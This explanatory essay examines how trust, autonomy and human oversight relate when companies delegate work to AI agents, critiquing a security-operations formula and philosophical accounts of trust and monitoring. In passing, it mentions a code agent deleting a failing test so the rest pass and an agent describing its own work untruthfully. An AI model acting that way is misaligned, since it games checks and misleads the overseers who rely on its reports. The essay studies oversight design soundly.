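# Trust, autonomy and human oversight in delegating decisions to AI systems

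## What trust, autonomy and oversight mean when a decision is delegated

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving it a task and some say over how to carry it out. Engineers who study how people work with machines have written about this kind of delegation since at least the 1970s, when the machines were autopilots, factory controllers and undersea vehicles. Today the systems are mostly AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can complete tasks of many steps by using software tools, for instance to run code or send messages. Anyone who delegates to an agent has to decide how much it may do alone and how closely somebody will check it, and brings some degree of trust to both decisions. Whether trust, autonomy and oversight change together depends a good deal on what the three words mean, and researchers have used each of them in several senses.

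A company that runs an online shop might give a software agent the job of maintaining the shop's code. The agent reads a bug report, finds the fault, writes a change and runs the tests. It may then merge the change (add it to the shared version of the code) and put that version live, or it may have to wait for an engineer. The company is the principal, the party that delegates and bears the consequences, and its engineers act on its behalf. The stakes are what the company loses if a delegated decision is wrong, and they vary widely within this one job. A misspelt word on a help page does almost no harm, but a fault in the payment code could charge thousands of customers twice.

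Delegation begins when an AI agent decides something that its user would otherwise have decided. An engineer who asks a chatbot to explain an error message, and then fixes the fault unaided, has used AI without handing over any control.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust in research on organisations concerns people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another" because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Three perceived qualities of the trusted party increase this willingness: ability, which is skill in a particular domain; benevolence, which is a wish to do the trusting party good; and integrity, which is adherence to principles that the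 trusting party accepts. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

Ability applies readily to the code agent. It is still specific to a domain, so a good record on web pages is weak evidence of ability with databases. Benevolence and integrity fit software less well. The nearest counterpart to benevolence is perhaps whether the agent pursues the task the company set and does not, say, delete a failing test so that the rest pass. For integrity, it is perhaps whether the agent describes its own work truthfully.

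Trust in this sense carries no risk until the trusting party acts on it. Mayer and colleagues proposed a simple rule for when it will act. Write T for the level of trust and R for the risk that the trusting party perceives in the situation, leaving aside what it thinks of the other party. It takes the risk if T > R and holds back if T < R. Since R includes the stakes, a company with one fixed level of trust in its agent can sensibly hand over the help pages and keep the payment code. The rule is only a sketch, because it gives no common unit for trust and risk, but it explains why more trust need not lead to more delegation if the stakes have also risen.

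Work on trust in machines usually starts from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. An agent here may be a person or a machine. The review draws on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is therefore an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. By this account, the willingness in the older definition is an intention rather than an attitude. Lee and See warned that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour confuses its effects with those of workload or self-confidence.

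A workable definition draws on both and treats trust as the principal's attitude of being willing to depend on the system under risk. This blurs the distinction between attitude and intention but keeps the one between attitude and behaviour, which matters more for delegation. Reliance is the observable behaviour of using the system's output or letting it act, and either can occur without the other. An engineer with fifty changes to review before a deadline may merge them unread despite having a low opinion of the agent. A colleague may trust the agent and still write a two-line fix by hand, because explaining the task would take longer.

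Researchers have often ignored the difference between trust and reliance. The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that many studies define or measure trust as reliance on a system or compliance with it, and counted this among the obstacles to progress. It also described cases where people do well to rely on an AI system that performs worse than they would, because doing so frees their attention for something more important. If a researcher measures engineers' trust in the code agent by counting the changes they merge unread, measured trust will rise whenever the company lets more changes through unread, whether or not the engineers trust the agent more.

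A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would make trust in it correct, such as a low rate of serious faults in the kind of code at hand. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separated actual from perceived trustworthiness and observed that a system can have either without the other. Engineers can make an agent reliable, but people's trust in it depends on their impressions, which sometimes rest on little evidence. The same review found that questionnaires tend to mix trust with perceived trustworthiness, asking in one scale whether respondents trust a system and whether they think it is reliable.

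Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is for the task at hand. Lee and See called trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their examples of the resulting failures long predate language models. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be calibrated on average but not for individual tasks. An engineer who trusts the code agent equally on page layouts and on payments may trust it too much on one and too little on the other.

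Some philosophers argue that people cannot trust a machine and can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair, because trust depends on another's good will or commitments and software has neither. Mayer and colleagues drew a similar boundary when they wrote that a farmer takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Everett and colleagues replied that the philosophical argument leaves open the psychological question of whether people trust AI, and cited a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That reply is enough for a study of delegation, because engineers have some such attitude to the agent and it may affect what they let it do, whether or not it counts as trust.

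### Autonomy: levels of automation and user roles

Autonomy here means the range of actions the system may take without a human decision. Attempts to grade it go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their ten-level scale is best known in the later wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the human afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and at its own discretion at level 9. At level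 10 it ignores the human.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when an engineer doesn't respond, though the two levels look similar on paper. At level 5, the code agent merges a change only after an engineer agrees, so the change has to wait if the engineer is at lunch. At level 6, the agent merges it unless somebody objects within the hour, so it can go through before the engineer gets back.

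Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that a single number is not enough to describe how automated a task is. They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. The code agent might search the logs and diagnose faults with no human involved, and propose a fix, but have no permission to merge anything. Another agent might have the same average level but a far more dangerous combination of levels across the stages.

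*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The last column below applies these levels to the online shop.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | Control the design must include | The code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent piece by piece | Invocation or approval before each action | Suggests lines while the engineer writes the change |
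| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and edits its work freely | Transfer of control both ways; a shared view of progress | Writes the tests while the engineer rewrites the faulty function |
| 3. Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences, and requests changes | Rich ways to give feedback | Plans and writes the whole change, and asks which of two designs the company prefers |
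| 4. Approver | Clears blockages and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Merges routine changes alone, and waits for a yes on payment code |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off-switch | Repairs, merges and puts code live; the engineer can only shut it down |

The order of "consultant" and "collaborator" on a scale depends on whether they describe the user or the AI system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, also lists an earlier one that uses both words for the AI system's role. On that scale, an AI consultant speaks when a human calls on it and ranks below an AI collaborator. The order is reversed when the words describe the user, because a user who is only a consultant has given up more control than one who collaborates.

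Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. They describe how developers could build an agent at each of the five levels using the same model, tools, computer and user request. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. If they are right, the online shop can adopt a better model without letting the agent merge more, because someone at the company decides how much it may merge.

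Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose first running it on a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a person gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The least involvement that suffices determines the level, so a more capable agent, which needs less help, scores higher. The procedure measures how much autonomy an agent could use successfully, but the word "may" in the definition of autonomy refers to how much its principal has granted it.

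### Oversight: approval, monitoring and audit

Oversight means that a human checks the system and has the power to correct or stop it. An engineer who reads the agent's logs but has no authority to halt it or undo its work is not overseeing it. Approval is checking before an action, as when an engineer reads a proposed change and agrees to the merge. Monitoring is checking during the action, when the engineer watches the agent work and can interrupt it. Audit is checking afterwards, for instance when the company examines a sample of last week's changes. An intervention is a human act that changes, interrupts or reverses what the system does, such as rejecting a change, halting a session or restoring yesterday's code.

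An audit can achieve more when the company can undo the action. The company can restore old code in minutes, but refunding customers takes longer, and it cannot recall an email that has reached them. Monitoring also has limits, which aviation encountered early. According to a human-factors design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, users cannot stay aware of a system's state by watching passively, and less active involvement may slow their response in an emergency. An engineer with a live view of the agent's session may therefore not be monitoring it effectively.

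Writing on the subject often describes people as "in", "on" or "out of the loop". The loop is the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which a controller runs a process. When a person is in the loop, the agent cannot proceed until that person acts. A person on the loop watches the cycle run and can interrupt it. When people are out of the loop, nobody can alter an action before it takes effect. An engineer who must approve a change is therefore in the loop, and one who monitors the agent is on it. An engineer who only audits a change is out of the loop for that change, but can still reverse it and tighten the rules for the next one. These terms describe a person's formal role, not how much attention they pay. Feng and colleagues note that approvers can lose interest and rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent which can earn money after one simple approval poses much the same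 risk as an agent that needs none.

Requiring approval limits autonomy by definition. If an engineer must agree to every merge, merging is not among the actions the agent may take without a human decision, and no experiment could show otherwise. Monitoring and audit do not limit autonomy by definition, because the company can let the agent merge everything and then have engineers read every line, or none. Some authors treat oversight in general as the inverse of autonomy, which settles by definition a question that is open to evidence for monitoring and audit. Feng and colleagues' wording suggests this view, since they define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and count even light supervision as involvement. In practical guidance, the relationship can run the other way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026),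 a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the same five roles and calls for more rigorous governance controls as autonomy rises.

Suppose the code agent goes a year without a serious fault and the engineers come to trust it more. The company might let it merge more changes alone, or might leave the rules as they are. If the company allows more merges, it could audit less because the agent has a good record, or audit more because more now depends on the agent's unreviewed decisions. If it stops auditing, the engineers might trust the agent more because they no longer hear of faults, or less because they no longer have evidence that there are none. The question is whether a change in trust, autonomy or oversight requires the other two to change, and in which direction.

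## A formula that ties oversight to autonomy and autonomy to trust

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) expresses trust, autonomy and human involvement as three equations. Anyone who knows the level of trust and how complex and risky a task is can calculate the autonomy and human involvement. The model is for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. These teams have an obvious reason to delegate, since a global study cited in the paper found that they received 4,484 alerts a day and that overloaded analysts ignored 67% of them.

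### The three equations

The first equation sets the system's autonomy, A:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk, and T the analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. The first bracket measures how demanding the task is, and the second measures how far trust falls short of 1. Their product is the autonomy the system loses, so a demanding task reduces its autonomy only to the extent that analysts don't trust it.

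The second equation gives human involvement, H:

H = 1 − A

People have full control at H = 1, and the system acts alone at H = 0. Mohsin and colleagues call H "human-in-the-loop" involvement, but they use the phrase for any human involvement, including watching.

The third equation builds trust out of three ingredients:

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

E is explainability (how well the system can justify its outputs), P is the system's performance history, and U is uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1, which makes T a weighted average.

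Mohsin and colleagues also divided autonomy into five levels, adapting the car industry's SAE scale of driving automation, and gave each level an approximate range of A.

| Level | A | What the system does | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | About 0 | Nothing | Read raw logs and block addresses by hand |
| 1. AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
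| 2. Semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Handles routine detections and prepares a response | Approve critical actions |
| 3. Conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails and isolates infected machines | Supervise, and step in when a case is unusual |
| 4. Fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Hunts for threats, contains ransomware and starts recovery | Audit decisions periodically and set policy |

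Suppose the system has found malware on a company server and could disconnect the server from the network. The diagnosis is moderately complex, so C = 0.6, and isolating the wrong server would stop the business, so R = 0.8. Let λ1 = 0.4 and λ2 = 0.6. These values are only illustrative. The first bracket is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72. If trust is 0.5, A = 1 − 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64 and H = 0.36. If trust rises to 0.9, A = 1 − 0.72 × 0.1, or about 0.93, and H is about 0.07.

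The increase in trust raises the system to level 4, where analysts audit its decisions instead of approving them. The starting value of 0.64 has no level because it falls in a gap between levels 2 and 3. Similar gaps exist below 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9. A team using the formula to find its level would have to decide how to fill these gaps.

### Testing the model line by line

The equation H = 1 − A defines human involvement (H) in terms of autonomy (A), so no data could show the two to be unrelated. If a researcher scored A for a hundred tasks and calculated H from it, the two would correlate at exactly −1 whatever the analysts did. A real test would need a separate measure of human involvement, such as the hours analysts spend reading the system's logs. Those hours might fall, stay level or rise as autonomy grew, and in some usage data autonomy and human interruptions rise together.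 Mohsin and colleagues introduce the equation by citing earlier research for the claim that human involvement "tends to decrease" as autonomy increases, but the equation allows no exceptions to that tendency.

It is also unclear what kind of involvement H measures. At level 4, H is close to zero, yet analysts still audit the system's decisions. A centre that audits every decision the next morning and one that audits one in a thousand could have the same A, and therefore the same H. The equation works much better if H covers only approval, because requiring approval limits autonomy by definition. If a system may take 64 of every 100 actions without approval, a person must approve the other 36.

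Other frameworks also treat oversight as part of autonomy. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a model for scoring the risk of AI agents, rates autonomy on a five-point scale. At point 3 a person reads the action logs daily, and at point 5 nobody reviews individual actions. Two agents with identical permissions would therefore get different autonomy scores if somebody read the logs of only one. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also define autonomy by how much human involvement a system requires. However, they use a second scale for what the system can do and whether anyone can undo it, while Mohsin and colleagues have only R to cover all of that.

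European law treats oversight and autonomy as separate quantities. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, the oversight measures for a high-risk system must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The natural reading is that a more autonomous system needs more oversight, which would be impossible if H = 1 − A, because oversight would then fall as autonomy rose. A legal duty isn't evidence of how people behave, and this one isn't yet in force for the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, such as some biometric identification. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date.

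The equation for trust (T) includes E, P and U but neither A nor H, so influence runs one way, from the system's properties to trust, then to autonomy, then to human involvement. In their text, however, Mohsin and colleagues describe something closer to a loop. They expect trust to grow with use, and give the example of a new malware detector that starts with passive monitoring and takes an active role once it has proved accurate. A team could imitate this by updating P every month. But what the team knows about the system's performance depends on how much of its work somebody checked, and the equations have no term for the amount of checking.

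Security professionals do seem to reason in the direction that the equations leave out. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 of them, mostly senior managers, about how much autonomy they would give AI tools. Their trust rested on human oversight, experience with the tool and the tool's transparency. Many trusted AI only because they could check its work, a principle one of them described as "never trust, and verify". Some also expected to need less oversight as good experience accumulated, so trust and oversight influenced each other. The interviews are better evidence of how experts think about delegation than of what they do, since using AI for most daily tasks was still hypothetical for them.

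The interviewees also considered whether an action can be reversed and how urgent it is, neither of which has its own symbol in the formula. One interviewee pointed out that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection. When an attack would be damaging and the response was reversible, the experts preferred a system that acted too early to one that waited for them. A team could include reversibility in R, but urgency is harder to fit in. The formula does not separate the risk of acting wrongly from the risk of acting late, so a dangerous attack seems to call for a high R, which lowers autonomy.

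The third equation is arguably about trustworthiness rather than trust. Explainability and performance history describe the system, and nothing in the equation describes the analyst, so it gives any two analysts who use the same system the same level of trust. Mohsin and colleagues warn against overtrust, but the equation can't represent it unless E, P and U stand for the analysts' impressions. Because the equation averages the three, strength in one can also offset weakness in another. With equal weights, a system that explains itself perfectly, shows no uncertainty and has failed at every task would get a trust score of 0.67. On the server task, that gives A = 0.76, which is enough for level 3.

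Full trust gives full autonomy at any level of risk, because when T = 1 the second bracket is zero and A = 1 however large C and R are. A defender could argue that no real system earns complete trust, and that one which deserved it would need no approval anyway, but risk has little effect on autonomy even when trust is high but incomplete. At a trust of 0.9, raising the risk of the server task from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 lowers autonomy only from 0.93 to 0.92. Trust also raises autonomy most on the most demanding tasks. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.29 to autonomy on the server task, but only 0.08 on an easy task whose first bracket is 0.2. Mohsin and colleagues clearly don't want this result, because they write that decisions such as taking down a service should stay under human oversight, but their equation has no term that ensures this.

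At the other end of the scale, A can fall below zero. If both weights are 1, which the model permits, the first bracket for the server task is 1.4. A trust of 0.2 then gives A = −0.12 and H = 1.12, although both are supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Requiring λ1 and λ2 to add up to no more than 1 would fix this.

That repair doesn't help with easy tasks, where the formula gives a system a lot of autonomy even if nobody trusts it. With a first bracket of 0.2 and no trust at all, A is 0.8. Yet Mohsin and colleagues list high trust for blocking a known malicious address, which is routine, and low trust for investigating a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that defenders did not know about. They label this column as the trust required for safe delegation, but one would expect the hardest task to require the most. "Low" makes more sense as the trust that analysts actually have in the system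 for such work. T seems to stand for both required and actual trust, which a team needs to compare when deciding whether to delegate.

### What the case study measured

Mohsin and colleagues illustrated the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on a large language model. They tested it in wargames on the simulated network of a shipping port, with teams of four attackers and ten defenders. The attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors in the shipping channel, sabotage a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt an autonomous train. CyberAlly filtered alerts, investigated incidents and proposed responses, and analysts had to approve its major actions.

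In the reported results, false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time per incident from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The share of tickets that the system opened automatically rose from 10% to 75%. These figures measure how well the analysts and the assistant performed together. Only the last comes close to measuring autonomy, and it covers a single kind of action.

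The evidence on trust is narrative. Analysts at first checked everything CyberAlly produced, then came to treat it as a reliable collaborator, and its role grew from level 1 to level 2 and, for some low-risk tasks, level 3. Mohsin and colleagues report no trust scores and no values for C, R, E, P or U, and they did not estimate any of the five weights. The same account would also fit a formula without trust, in which the analysts gave the assistant more work as they learned how accurate it was. Some of the improvement may have come from the analysts, who struggled to communicate with CyberAlly at first and learned to phrase their requests better.

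In *CyberAlly*, an earlier description of the system, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 60,000 alert messages during a two-day exercise and trained a classifier to separate suspicious alerts from harmless ones. The classifier's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 0.95 out of 1. That score could serve as a value for P, but they did not measure trust, autonomy or oversight.

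λ1 and λ2 would not be especially hard to estimate, because the first equation can be rewritten as 1 − A = λ1·C(1 − T) + λ2·R(1 − T), which is linear in both weights. A standard regression could estimate them from separate scores for trust, complexity, risk and the autonomy granted on a few hundred tasks, and a poor fit would count against the formula.

### High automation with high human control

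Five years before this model appeared, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued against the assumption behind H = 1 − A, that more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) traced the assumption to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, and Shneiderman admitted repeating it in a textbook of his own. He cited the SAE scale, from which Mohsin and colleagues adapted their levels, as an example of misleading one-dimensional thinking. He proposed putting automation and human control on separate axes, and illustrated the four combinations of high and low with pain-relief devices for hospital patients.

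| Design | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| A drip delivers a fixed dose | Low | Low |
| The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lockout prevents overdosing | Low | High |
| A machine chooses the dose from sensor data and the time of day | High | Low |
| The patient squeezes a trigger, a machine adjusts the dose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of devices | High | High |

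If A is automation and H is human control, Mohsin and colleagues' equation can represent only the two middle rows. Shneiderman recommends the kind of design in the last row for complex and poorly understood tasks, but he gives no trial results for it.

His everyday example is the digital camera, which sets the focus and aperture while its user chooses the composition and the moment. Each of these decisions still belongs to one party, so the equation may hold for a single decision at a single time. But people usually delegate whole jobs made up of many decisions, and a system can do much of a job alone while a person keeps a great deal of control.

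Control can also operate over different time frames. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, described how NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves while controllers on Earth choose their destinations and handle equipment failures. In an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane from minute to minute, and managers use recorded flight data to plan maintenance from week to week. A single value of A for the airliner could describe only one of these time frames.

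These examples justify rejecting H = 1 − A as a definition, but they don't establish how often oversight and autonomy trade off in practice. Many of them concern control in a broader sense than oversight. Someone who sets a thermostat, for example, is instructing a machine rather than checking its work. The hospital control centre and the airline's flight data are more relevant. Shneiderman chose cases that suited his argument, and he acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. He also did not claim that both should always be high. An airbag must act too fast for anyone to intervene, and people who play the piano generally want to do it themselves.

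Some trade-off may remain even in Shneiderman's framework. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's review of his later book, describes the goal as the most automation "that still enables the highest level of human supervisory control". The word "still" suggests that beyond some point, more automation would reduce control. Separate axes are useful even so, because they distinguish the two failures that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, calls over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Its designers had left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and had not trained pilots to override it. They could have documented the system and trained the pilots without making it any less automated.

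### What the formula is good for

Mohsin and colleagues were designing a way to run a security team, and their formula is more useful as a design rule than as a theory of how trust works. At any given level of trust short of complete, it sensibly allows less autonomy for riskier or more complex tasks. A team using it has to set autonomy task by task and write down how much weight it gives to risk, so managers can debate that weight before an incident.

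If H covers only approvals, the formula can also help with staffing. Suppose a centre's system wants to take 4,000 actions a day, A is the share it may take without asking, and each approval takes an analyst one minute. Approvals would take 24 analyst-hours a day at A = 0.64 and less than five at A = 0.93. A manager who can't spare the 24 hours will be tempted to enter a higher value for trust, so someone else should probably set it.

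*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar rule without a formula, in which humans intervene less often as a system demonstrates its reliability. It adds two safeguards that the formula lacks. High-risk actions such as large transactions always trigger human review, and a human authority must approve and document every increase in autonomy. Under the formula alone, one good month could raise P, and therefore A, without anyone deciding that the system should do more.

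A team can also give the system more autonomy without trusting it more, by limiting the damage it can do. In one such method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent produces drafts or pending records that a person can amend before they take effect. On the server task, the team might let the system isolate a server for only ten minutes unless an analyst extends the block. If that cut R from 0.8 to 0.3, the first bracket would fall to 0.42, and A would rise from 0.64 to 0.79 with trust still at 0.5.

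A team that adopts the formula should keep λ1 + λ2 at or below 1 and cap A for the riskiest actions, whatever the level of trust. It should use H only for approvals, and separately record what the system may do, how much of its work people check and how quickly they can undo a mistake. The team could then give the system more autonomy while auditing it more closely, which the original equations cannot represent.

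## Whether trusting an AI system means not checking it

If the online shop lets its code agent merge more changes alone and, in the same month, has its engineers audit a larger share of them, it increases both the agent's autonomy and its own oversight. It is harder to say whether the shop's trust in the agent has risen or fallen. Many philosophers hold that checking up on someone is a way of not trusting them, so for them the extra audits count as a loss of trust. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, Italian researchers who study software agents, argued that checks can also create trust where it was missing.

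### Trust as doing without checks

In *Can we trust trust* (1988), the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as the subjective probability one party assigns to another doing something that affects the first party's plans. The first party makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever could. In a chapter of the same book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Partha Dasgupta likewise wrote that trust is relevant "before one can monitor" what others do.

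Under these definitions, trust comes before monitoring but does not exclude it. An engineer can judge that an overnight merge will probably succeed and still read the log in the morning. Mayer and colleagues' definition also allows monitoring, since it requires only that willingness to be vulnerable not depend on the ability to monitor.

The philosopher Annette Baier came closer to the exclusive view. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she began from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about. She could not watch her stamp collection at all times or take her rubber tree on her travels, so other people had to look after them. In a later lecture, *Trust*, she described trusting people as being willing to give them "discretionary powers in matters of concern to us". Giving someone discretion rules out approving their every step, but it does not obviously rule out auditing what they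 did. A friend who looks after the stamps for a month has discretion over them even if Baier counts them when she gets home.

By 2013 Baier had gone further. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) quotes her as writing that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and that increasing them displays less trust. She still allowed the trusting party a minimum of checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry is more cautious and suggests that monitoring reduces trust perhaps only beyond some threshold.

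The philosopher Arnon Keren explains why checking might count against trust even when it takes no time or effort. In his view, trusting someone gives a person reasons to leave aside evidence they could collect. For example, someone who trusts a friend with a secret does not ask around to see whether it has got out. If Keren is right, an engineer who reads the code agent's logs out of curiosity is doing something that trusting the agent would give them reason not to do.

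Most of this work concerns trust between people. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that people can also have in objects. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone who tests the ground before each step across a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it. On a pavement, they trust the ground and think about something else as they walk. Trust of this kind is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt.

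People need such a disposition because they cannot question everything they depend on. In an essay for the New Statesman (2021), Nguyen described an online shopping list he shares with his spouse. He buys whatever is on it, often without remembering who added what. He called such openness "enormously efficient – and dangerous", since he acts on a bad entry as readily as a good one.

Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude still allows some checking. He accepts that trust can arise from deliberation, and climbers have to decide whether an old rope is still safe before they stop thinking about it. An engineer could similarly audit the code agent every Friday and accept its work without question from Monday to Thursday. Because this attitude belongs to a particular person, one engineer can also trust the agent while a colleague checks it. It is much harder for one person to trust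 the agent this way while watching everything it does.

### A measure of trust based on monitoring costs

Loi and colleagues quantified the opposition between trust and monitoring. They count both watching and intervening as monitoring, but only when they use the principal's resources, and they measure the resources the principal initially plans to use. Checking an agent's reputation before choosing it does not count as monitoring.

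Their measure has to satisfy two axioms. If the other party's perceived reliability stays the same, more monitoring means less trust. If monitoring stays the same, a larger expected net gain means more trust. The expected net gain is

S = p·G − (1 − p)·L

where p is the principal's confidence of success, G the gain from success and L the loss from failure. Loi and colleagues call S the "stakes", although it is a balance of gains and losses rather than the amount the principal could lose. Since monitoring usually makes success more likely, p and S both depend on m, the amount the principal plans to spend on it.

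Next, they assume that each extra dollar of monitoring lowers trust, t, at the rate

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)

Trust therefore falls faster when it is high, and more slowly when the principal expects to gain a lot. The number q sets how steeply this rate depends on the current level of trust. To solve the equation, the paper sets t = 1 when m = 0, so that full trust means no monitoring. With q = 2, the solution is t = 1/(1 + I), where I is the integral of 1/S over monitoring levels from zero to m.

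The simplest case has each dollar of monitoring raise the expected net gain by one dollar until success is certain. If ε is the net gain that the principal expects without any monitoring, then S = m + ε, and up to that point the formula becomes

t = 1 / (1 + ln((m + ε)/ε))

Loi and colleagues apply it to Claire, a chief executive who hands an innovation project to her team. Success would bring $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. She is 60% confident of success without monitoring, so ε = 0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 100,000 = $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring, which raises her confidence to 86% and her expected net gain to $115,000. Her trust is 1/(1 + ln 2.3), or about 0.55. She is very confident that the project will succeed, but much of that confidence comes from the monitoring.

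Even under this definition, trust and monitoring can rise together. Suppose that after a successful project Claire is 70% confident without monitoring, which raises ε to $75,000, and that she plans to spend $70,000 on monitoring the next project. Her trust rises to 0.60 even though she is monitoring more. The first axiom rules out a joint rise only while perceived reliability stays the same, and a good record changes perceived reliability.

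Loi and colleagues also describe a case in which greater trustworthiness gives a principal a reason to monitor more. Some workers forget or ignore corrections, so supervising them wastes money, and a manager may leave them alone with simple tasks. If such a worker became conscientious, supervision would be worth the money. Similarly, an engineer might have little reason to comment on the work of a code agent that repeats its mistakes despite feedback, but more reason once a new version takes comments into account.

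The measure works badly when a principal does not monitor at all. Because t = 1 whenever m = 0, Claire would get a perfect trust score if she did no monitoring, even if she were only 41% confident. The engineer who merges fifty changes unread despite a low opinion of the agent would also get a perfect score, as long as he expects a net gain. Loi and colleagues say that a principal who cannot monitor and has low expectations should count as having low trust, but their formula does not give that result.

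The price of monitoring also affects the score. If a new tool halved what Claire pays for the same monitoring, her trust score would rise from 0.55 to 0.71, even though what she checked and what she thought of her team hadn't changed. Loi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing scores only between settings that are alike in such respects. This seriously restricts comparisons for AI systems, because the cost of checking them depends heavily on the available tools. The method also still relies on self-report, which it might have replaced, because estimating q requires asking Claire how much she would trust her team at two low levels of monitoring.

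### Control as a source of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, accepted that control is at odds with trust in the narrow sense of confidence in the other party's own willingness and competence. But this confidence is only one component of what they called global trust, and if it isn't enough for a principal to rely on the other party, control can provide the rest.

The online shop may doubt that its code agent is competent to change the payment code on its own. If it adds a thorough set of tests and a way to restore the old code within a minute, it may reasonably let the agent go ahead. Its opinion of the agent hasn't changed, but its global trust has risen.

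Control can also raise or lower trust in the agent being controlled. In *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (2002), Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that control makes an agent more reliable in some circumstances and less reliable in others. It increases trust when it makes the agent more willing or more effective. For example, a coding agent that sees which tests its change has failed can correct the change before anyone merges it, and the engineers may come to trust its work more. If the agent has to stop for approval every few minutes, its work may get worse and they may trust it less.

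To use any control, a principal has to trust the control or whoever operates it, and has to trust the agent to respond to it properly. If the shop uses a second AI system to review the first one's changes, it needs grounds for trusting the reviewer, and adding a third system would raise the same problem. In practice, the principal can stop adding checks once there is one that is easier to judge than the agent. For example, an engineer can read a test that compares the amount charged with the price of the order and see what it would catch far more easily than she can predict what the agent will write.

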